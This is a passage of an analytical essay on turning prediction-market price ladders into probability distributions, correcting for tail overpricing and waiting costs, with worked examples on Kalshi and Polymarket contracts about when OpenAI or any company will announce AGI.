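The mean is less stable because it weights each date by its probability, and the late tail has no specific date. If the late tail is dated 2045, the pull moves the mean by about three months. If it is dated 2100, the true mean is already in mid-2044, thirteen years after the median, and the pull adds another two years. If some of the late tail is "never", the mean is undefined unless the reader excludes the cases in which the event doesn't happen.

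The exclusive ladder's floors do move the median, since thirteen of the fifteen overpriced rungs are on the late side. They move the mean much further:

| Summary | From the true chances | From rescaled prices | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Early August 2031 | Mid-October 2031 | 2 months |
| Mean, last rung counted as mid-2046 | Late October 2031 | Late June 2032 | 8 months |
| Mean, last rung counted as 2100 | Late December 2031 | Late December 2032 | 12 months |

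The choice hardly matters in some markets. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, turned Kalshi's exclusive temperature ladders into forecasts for 7,590 days in seven American cities. He accepted ladders whose prices totaled 70 to 130 cents, so the one in the example would have passed. He assumed that 95% of each open tail lay within five degrees of the nearest rung. His means and medians still agreed to within 0.05°F overall. Tomorrow's high can't fall far beyond the last rung, but a date can easily be forty years past it. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* also places each open tail close to the neighboring rung, which is sensible for monthly inflation but would be arbitrary for a date.

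### How well do real distributions hold up?

Diercks and colleagues tested whole distributions for inflation, unemployment and the US federal funds rate, 28 days before each announcement and again on the day. They recorded how far up each predicted distribution the actual figure fell. If the distributions are right, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on. The results were close to this, and they judged the distributions fairly well calibrated. The main departure was that low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than predicted.

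That is somewhat reassuring about the middle of the distribution, but the test has little power at the ends. If a tail is priced at 3% but its true probability is 1%, the price implies that the outcome will land there 1.2 times on average in 40 monthly announcements, when the true average is 0.4. That difference is too small to detect in a single set of 40.

In the same study, Kalshi's prices for 2025 gave much more weight to severe outcomes, such as inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy, than professional forecasters did in surveys. Overpriced tails could explain this difference. The study also mentions two other possible explanations, a premium that people pay for protection against bad times and a real difference of opinion between retail traders and economists. Surveys can't settle whether the market's tails are right, but they have no price floor and don't tie up anyone's money,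 so a gap between surveys and market prices is a reason to check how cheap the outer contracts are.

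## How much of the early and late probability in AGI ladders is an artifact?

Kalshi lists two ladders on AGI. One, "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", has rungs for before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030. The other covers when any company will announce AGI, and its deadlines include July 1, 2026 and the end of 2030. Polymarket has a single contract on OpenAI. It opened on October 28, 2025 and has the same deadline as the first rung of Kalshi's OpenAI ladder, December 31, 2026.

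All of these contracts pay if a company says it has built AGI, whether or not that is true. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a cryptocurrency wallet's copy of the first ladder, names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* also accepts an announcement by "an official representative of the company" and allows credible reporting as evidence. The difference between announcing AGI and building it may be large. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, thought AGI was as likely to arise before 2036 as after. A few months later, Kalshi's traders put the chance that some company would announce it by the end of 2030 at 62%.

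The Polymarket contract is much smaller than the "billions of dollars at stake" that PredictStreet (2026) attributes to such markets in a promotional article on the OpenAI ladder. By June 2026, 504 people had traded $78,000 on the contract, and its liquidity was $9,139, according to the tracking site Struct. Suppose a trader thought the chance was 5% and found buyers for 5,000 Yes contracts at 14 cents. She would have to put up $4,300 to earn $450 on average. That's a good return, but few professionals would study OpenAI's plans for $450. Traders had paid only $71 in fees in total, so fees were not the obstacle.

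### The "before 2027" price over the winter

The Information reported that, around the end of 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. Suppose Yes traded at 11 cents on one exchange and 15 cents on the other. A trader could have bought Yes on the first for 11 cents and No on the second for 85, paying 96 cents to receive a dollar a year later. The return would have been 4.2% before fees, about the same as holding cash. The 4-cent gap could therefore persist because traders had little extra profit to gain by closing it, even though it was more than a quarter of the higher price.

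Even that dollar wasn't certain, because the two exchanges have different rules. If an OpenAI executive said something ambiguous, Polymarket might settle Yes and Kalshi No. A trader with Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket would then lose both bets.

These are Kalshi's prices for the OpenAI ladder in early 2026, in cents. Octagon AI, a site that analyzes Kalshi's markets, listed prices for both Yes and No, which reveal the bid and the ask:

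| Date in 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 (PredictStreet) | 14 | not given | 42 |
| Before mid-March (Octagon AI) | bid 15, ask 16 | bid 27, ask 28 | bid 43, ask 48 |
| April 3 (Solflare) | 15 | 26 | 44 |

Octagon AI uses the ask as its "implied probability", so it puts the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 48%, although the midpoint of the bid and ask was 45.5%. The same order book could have produced both that 48% and the 44% on April 3, because 44 cents lies between the earlier bid and ask. The lower number therefore doesn't necessarily mean that traders had become more doubtful.

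The "before 2027" contract rose from 14 cents on February 9 to 15 on April 3, which is a little surprising. If an announcement were equally likely on every day, the price should have dropped to about 12, because a sixth of the remaining time had passed. Price steps, fees and forgone interest can't explain why it didn't fall, because none of them grows as the deadline approaches. Either traders came to think an announcement was more likely, or buyers of Yes largely ignored how much time was left.

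The interest traders give up on their cash can't explain much of the level either. A trader who bought No at 85 cents on April 3 and turned out to be right would make 17.6% in nine months. Even if she thought there was a 5% chance of losing everything, she could expect almost 12%. If cash earned 4% a year, buying No on an impossible event over the same period would return less than cash only if Yes traded below 2.9 cents.

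### A later deadline at a lower price

On March 28, 2026, the any-company ladder had two rungs in the wrong order. These are the prices in PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), with the probability that subtraction gives for each period:

| Deadline | Price | Implied chance since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 51 cents | 51% |
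| Before July 2028 | 48 cents | −3% |
| Before 2029 | 56 cents | 8% |
| Before 2030 | 57 cents | 1% |
| Before 2031 | 62 cents | 5% |
| Later or never | none | 38% |

The July contract should cost at least as much as the April one. If both prices had been live offers, a trader could have bought No on April for 49 cents and Yes on July for 48. That pair always pays at least a dollar and would have cost 97 cents, but Kalshi's 3.5-cent fee would have raised the total to 100.5 cents, leaving no riskless profit.

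She would still have a very good bet, because for a net cost of half a cent she would get a second dollar if the announcement came in April, May or June of 2028. Traders would probably have taken such an offer quickly, so the two prices probably didn't exist at the same moment. Kalshi's site displays the last trade, and if PredictMarketCap copies that number, one price could be days older than the other. The bid-ask spread could also have caused the reversal. Both contracts might have had a bid of 47 cents and an ask of 52, with one last traded near the ask and the other near the bid.

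The table also implies that companies are five times as likely to make the announcement in 2030 as in 2029, and there is no obvious reason for that. Such errors don't affect the late tail unless they are in the last price, but they show that a single quote can easily be off by 3 cents or more.

### Three corrections

PredictMarketCap tells its readers that a price of 65 cents means a probability of 65%. The Information, Octagon AI and PredictStreet also treat prices as probabilities, without adjusting for bias or the wait until settlement. The evidence in the earlier sections allows three adjustments.

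One is the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi contracts in sets where any number can pay. For a price of *P* cents, it gives a chance, in percent, of

1.036*P* − 1.839.

At 15 cents this is 13.7%. The line describes contracts in their last ten days, so it includes almost no effect of waiting.

Another adjustment allows for the wait. Earlier, the discount factor *D* gave the range of prices at which a trader with a given belief would stay out of the market. Turned around, it gives the beliefs at which she would stay out at a given price. In dollars, a price *p* is compatible with any chance from

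1 − (1 − *p*)/*D* to *p*/*D*.

On April 3, the "before 2027" rung had 273 days left. With cash at 4% a year, *D* is 0.971. A trader who earned no interest on her position would therefore have no reason to trade at 15 cents if she thought the chance was between 12.5% and 15.4%. If Kalshi paid her 3.5% on the position, that range would narrow to 14.7% to 15.1%. The top of each range is slightly too high because a Yes contract can pay out before the deadline.

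The remaining adjustment is to treat any price within one spread of the exchange's minimum price as an upper limit on the probability. If the minimum and the spread are both 1 cent, a price of 2 cents should be read as a probability between zero and 2%.

The table applies all three to the OpenAI ladder of April 3 and to the last rung of the any-company ladder six days earlier:

| Method | OpenAI, before 2027 | OpenAI, 2030 or later, or never | Any company, 2031 or later, or never |
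|---|---|---|---|
| Price read as a probability | 15% | 56% | 38% |
| Kalshi line | 13.7% | 56.3% | 37.6% |
| Wait, no interest on positions | 12.5% to 15.4% | 49% to 65% | 25% to 46% |
| Wait, 3.5% interest on positions | 14.7% to 15.1% | 55% to 57% | 37% to 39% |
| Upper limit near the floor | no change | no change | no change |

Applying the Kalshi line lowers the early tail by 1.3 points and changes each late tail by less than half a point. The floor has no effect, because the cheapest contract costs 15 cents. Perhaps nobody outside Kalshi knows which price grid applies to these ladders, but even one-cent steps would make little difference at these prices.

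The ranges are wide only when traders earn no interest while they wait, and they are widest for the late tails, which depend on the contracts with the longest time to run. They show how far a trader's belief could be from the price before trading would earn her more than a savings account, so the late tail isn't necessarily wrong by that much. Kalshi pays interest on positions, so the narrower ranges are more realistic there if enough of the people who trade these contracts qualify for it.

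### Why the late tails err in opposite directions

The Kalshi line lowers prices below 51 cents and raises those above. It slightly lowers the last rung of the OpenAI ladder, which was at 44 cents, so that ladder understated the chance of a late announcement or none. It raises the last rung of the any-company ladder, which was at 62 cents, so that ladder overstated the chance.

By this measure, both errors are too small to matter. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found larger errors in the middle of Polymarket's price range. If the any-company contract were mispriced as much as Polymarket purchases at 60 to 65 cents, its late tail would be about 31% instead of 38%. An error as large as the one at 35 to 40 cents would raise OpenAI's late tail from 56% to about 62%. These estimates pool every kind of Polymarket contract, so they suggest at most that the Kalshi line may understate the errors.

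The wait for payment has a similar effect if the price settles in the middle of the range at which nobody wants to trade. If positions earn no interest and the contracts pay at the deadline, the corrected late tails are 57% for OpenAI and 35.5% for any company. But these contracts pay soon after an announcement. If the announcement is equally likely to come at any time before the deadline, the corrected figures are 58.6% and 38.6%.

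OpenAI's late tail looks too small under every assumption. The any-company late tail looks too large according to the Kalshi and Polymarket data, but early payment can cancel that error or slightly reverse it. The direction of the error is uncertain because the last rung is priced at 62 cents, which is close to the dividing line, but it would have been clear at 85 cents.

### What if the bias is larger for these contracts?

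The Kalshi line may understate the overpricing at the early end too. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Yes was overpriced by 4.5 percentage points in the average Kalshi market about a single company or person. The OpenAI ladder is about a single company, and subtracting 4.5 points from its 15-cent contract leaves 10.5%.

The Kalshi line gives 13.7%, but it was fitted to contracts with almost no wait, so the earlier correction for the wait can be applied as well. If sellers earn no interest and the wait has raised the price as much as it can, the chance falls to about 11%.

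The Intrade formula of Page and Clemen, which does cover long waits, makes a much larger correction. It turns the "before 2027" rung, at 15 cents with 273 days left, into a 6% chance. That would make most of the early tail an artifact. But the same formula turns the "before 2028" rung, at 26 cents with 638 days left, into a 1.7% chance, and an announcement before 2028 can't be less likely than one before 2027. Both waits are within the range of Page and Clemen's data, so extrapolation alone doesn't explain the contradiction.

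Rounding may be responsible, since the formula's exponent could fall by as little as 0.0005 a day instead of 0.001. With that value, the two rungs come out at 9.5% and 14.8%, which is at least a possible order. Any correction can be tested by applying it to every rung and checking whether later dates are still at least as likely as earlier ones. Many corrections that seem to work on one contract will fail this test.

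With the versions that pass, the early tail on April 3 was between 10% and 15%, so the artifact is at most 5 points, or a third of the price. That estimate depends on a guess about how well old data from other subjects apply here, because almost no contracts like these have run for years and settled.

### Correcting away a real chance

The contract pays if OpenAI announces AGI, which the company can do whenever it likes. So even someone who was sure in April 2026 that nobody would build AGI that year could not have concluded that all 15 cents came from overpaying buyers.

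That possibility became easier to imagine in September, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, the CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang's post doesn't meet the rules of either Kalshi ladder, because he was describing another company's model. However, TechSpot reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thinks AGI is already here. Brockman plainly represents OpenAI, but whether a statement like his counts as an announcement is a question about wording, which no study of past prices can settle.

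A correction can also produce a negative probability. Subtracting 4.5 points from the price of a 3-cent contract does this, and so does applying the Kalshi line to a 1-cent contract. Replacing the negative number with zero treats the event as impossible, but in Becker's data, Yes contracts at 1 cent on Kalshi paid out about once in 170 cases.

The lower limit from the wait can be misread in the same way. With a year to go and no interest on positions, that limit is zero or less for every contract below 3.8 cents. An impossible event could therefore trade at those prices, but we can't conclude that an event is impossible because it trades there.

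Cheap long-dated contracts aren't always overpriced by as much as the wait allows. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a page from November 2026, has a ladder on the value of the AI company Anthropic when it goes public. The contract for $2.5 trillion or more had a bid of 0.2 cents and an ask of 0.3, with a deadline more than a year away. If cash earned 4% a year, a contract on an impossible event could have been priced as high as 4 cents before selling it alone beat holding cash. The price probably stayed low partly because sellers could share collateral across the ladder and the contracts may settle well before the deadline. An AGI ladder is cumulative, so its sellers can't share collateral in the same way. Still, subtracting the maximum effect from every cheap contract would have overcorrected the price of this one.

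### The last weeks of a contract

The danger of overcorrecting is greatest just before a deadline. The "before 2027" contract was at 15 cents on April 3. If the daily chance of an announcement had stayed the same since then, the contract would be worth about 1.2 cents with three weeks left. Its price would have fallen from a level that hardly needs correcting to one where the corrections give different results, only because less time remained.

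Suppose the contract trades at 2 cents at that point. The wait explains only about 0.2 cents of that price, even if the position earns no interest. The Kalshi line gives a chance of 0.2%, or about one in 430. On Polymarket, the average error for contracts below 10 cents was never much more than half a percentage point, which suggests a chance of about 1.5%, or one in 67. The second estimate is about six times the first, although they differ by little more than a percentage point.

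One way to choose between 0.2% and 1.5% is to ask which mistake would be worse. Forecasters often use a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened. Saying 0.2% when the truth is 1.5% adds nearly twice as much to the expected penalty as saying 1.5% when the truth is 0.2%. If a forecaster says zero and the event happens, the penalty is infinite. For a price this close to the floor, "at most 2%" is safer than either figure, and a forecaster who must give a single number should give one above zero.

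On the Anthropic ladder, the contract for a value below $1.25 trillion had a bid of 0.6 cents and an ask of 2.4 cents. Polymarket's page showed the midpoint, 1.5%, in one place and a rounded 2% in another. Because the ask was four times the bid, the choice of price affected the implied probability more than most of the corrections would.

The settlement of the "before 2027" contracts will be only weak evidence of how accurate the April price was. A No had an 85% chance if the true chance of a Yes on April 3 was 15%, and a 90% chance if it was 10%, so a No would favor the lower estimate by only 1.06 to 1. A Yes would favor the higher estimate by 1.5 to 1.

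### The range that survives

These are the probabilities that remain plausible for the spring 2026 prices. The middle column assumes that traders who earn 3.5% on their positions keep the price in line, and the last column assumes that nobody earns interest. Both allow for the larger biases found on Polymarket and in Kalshi's single-company markets:

| Outcome | Price read as a probability | With interest | Without interest |
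|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces before 2027 | 15% | 10% to 15% | 10% to 15% |
| OpenAI announces in 2030 or later, or never | 56% | 55% to 62% | 49% to 65% |
| First company announces in 2031 or later, or never | 38% | 31% to 39% | 25% to 46% |

Stale trades and wide spreads could move any of these ranges by another few points. The OpenAI "before 2030" contract had a 5-cent spread, which is more than the Kalshi line or the wait with interest would change its price. The prices also predate Astra, so the ranges describe what the ladders implied in spring. Getting current odds would require repeating the calculation with current bids and asks.
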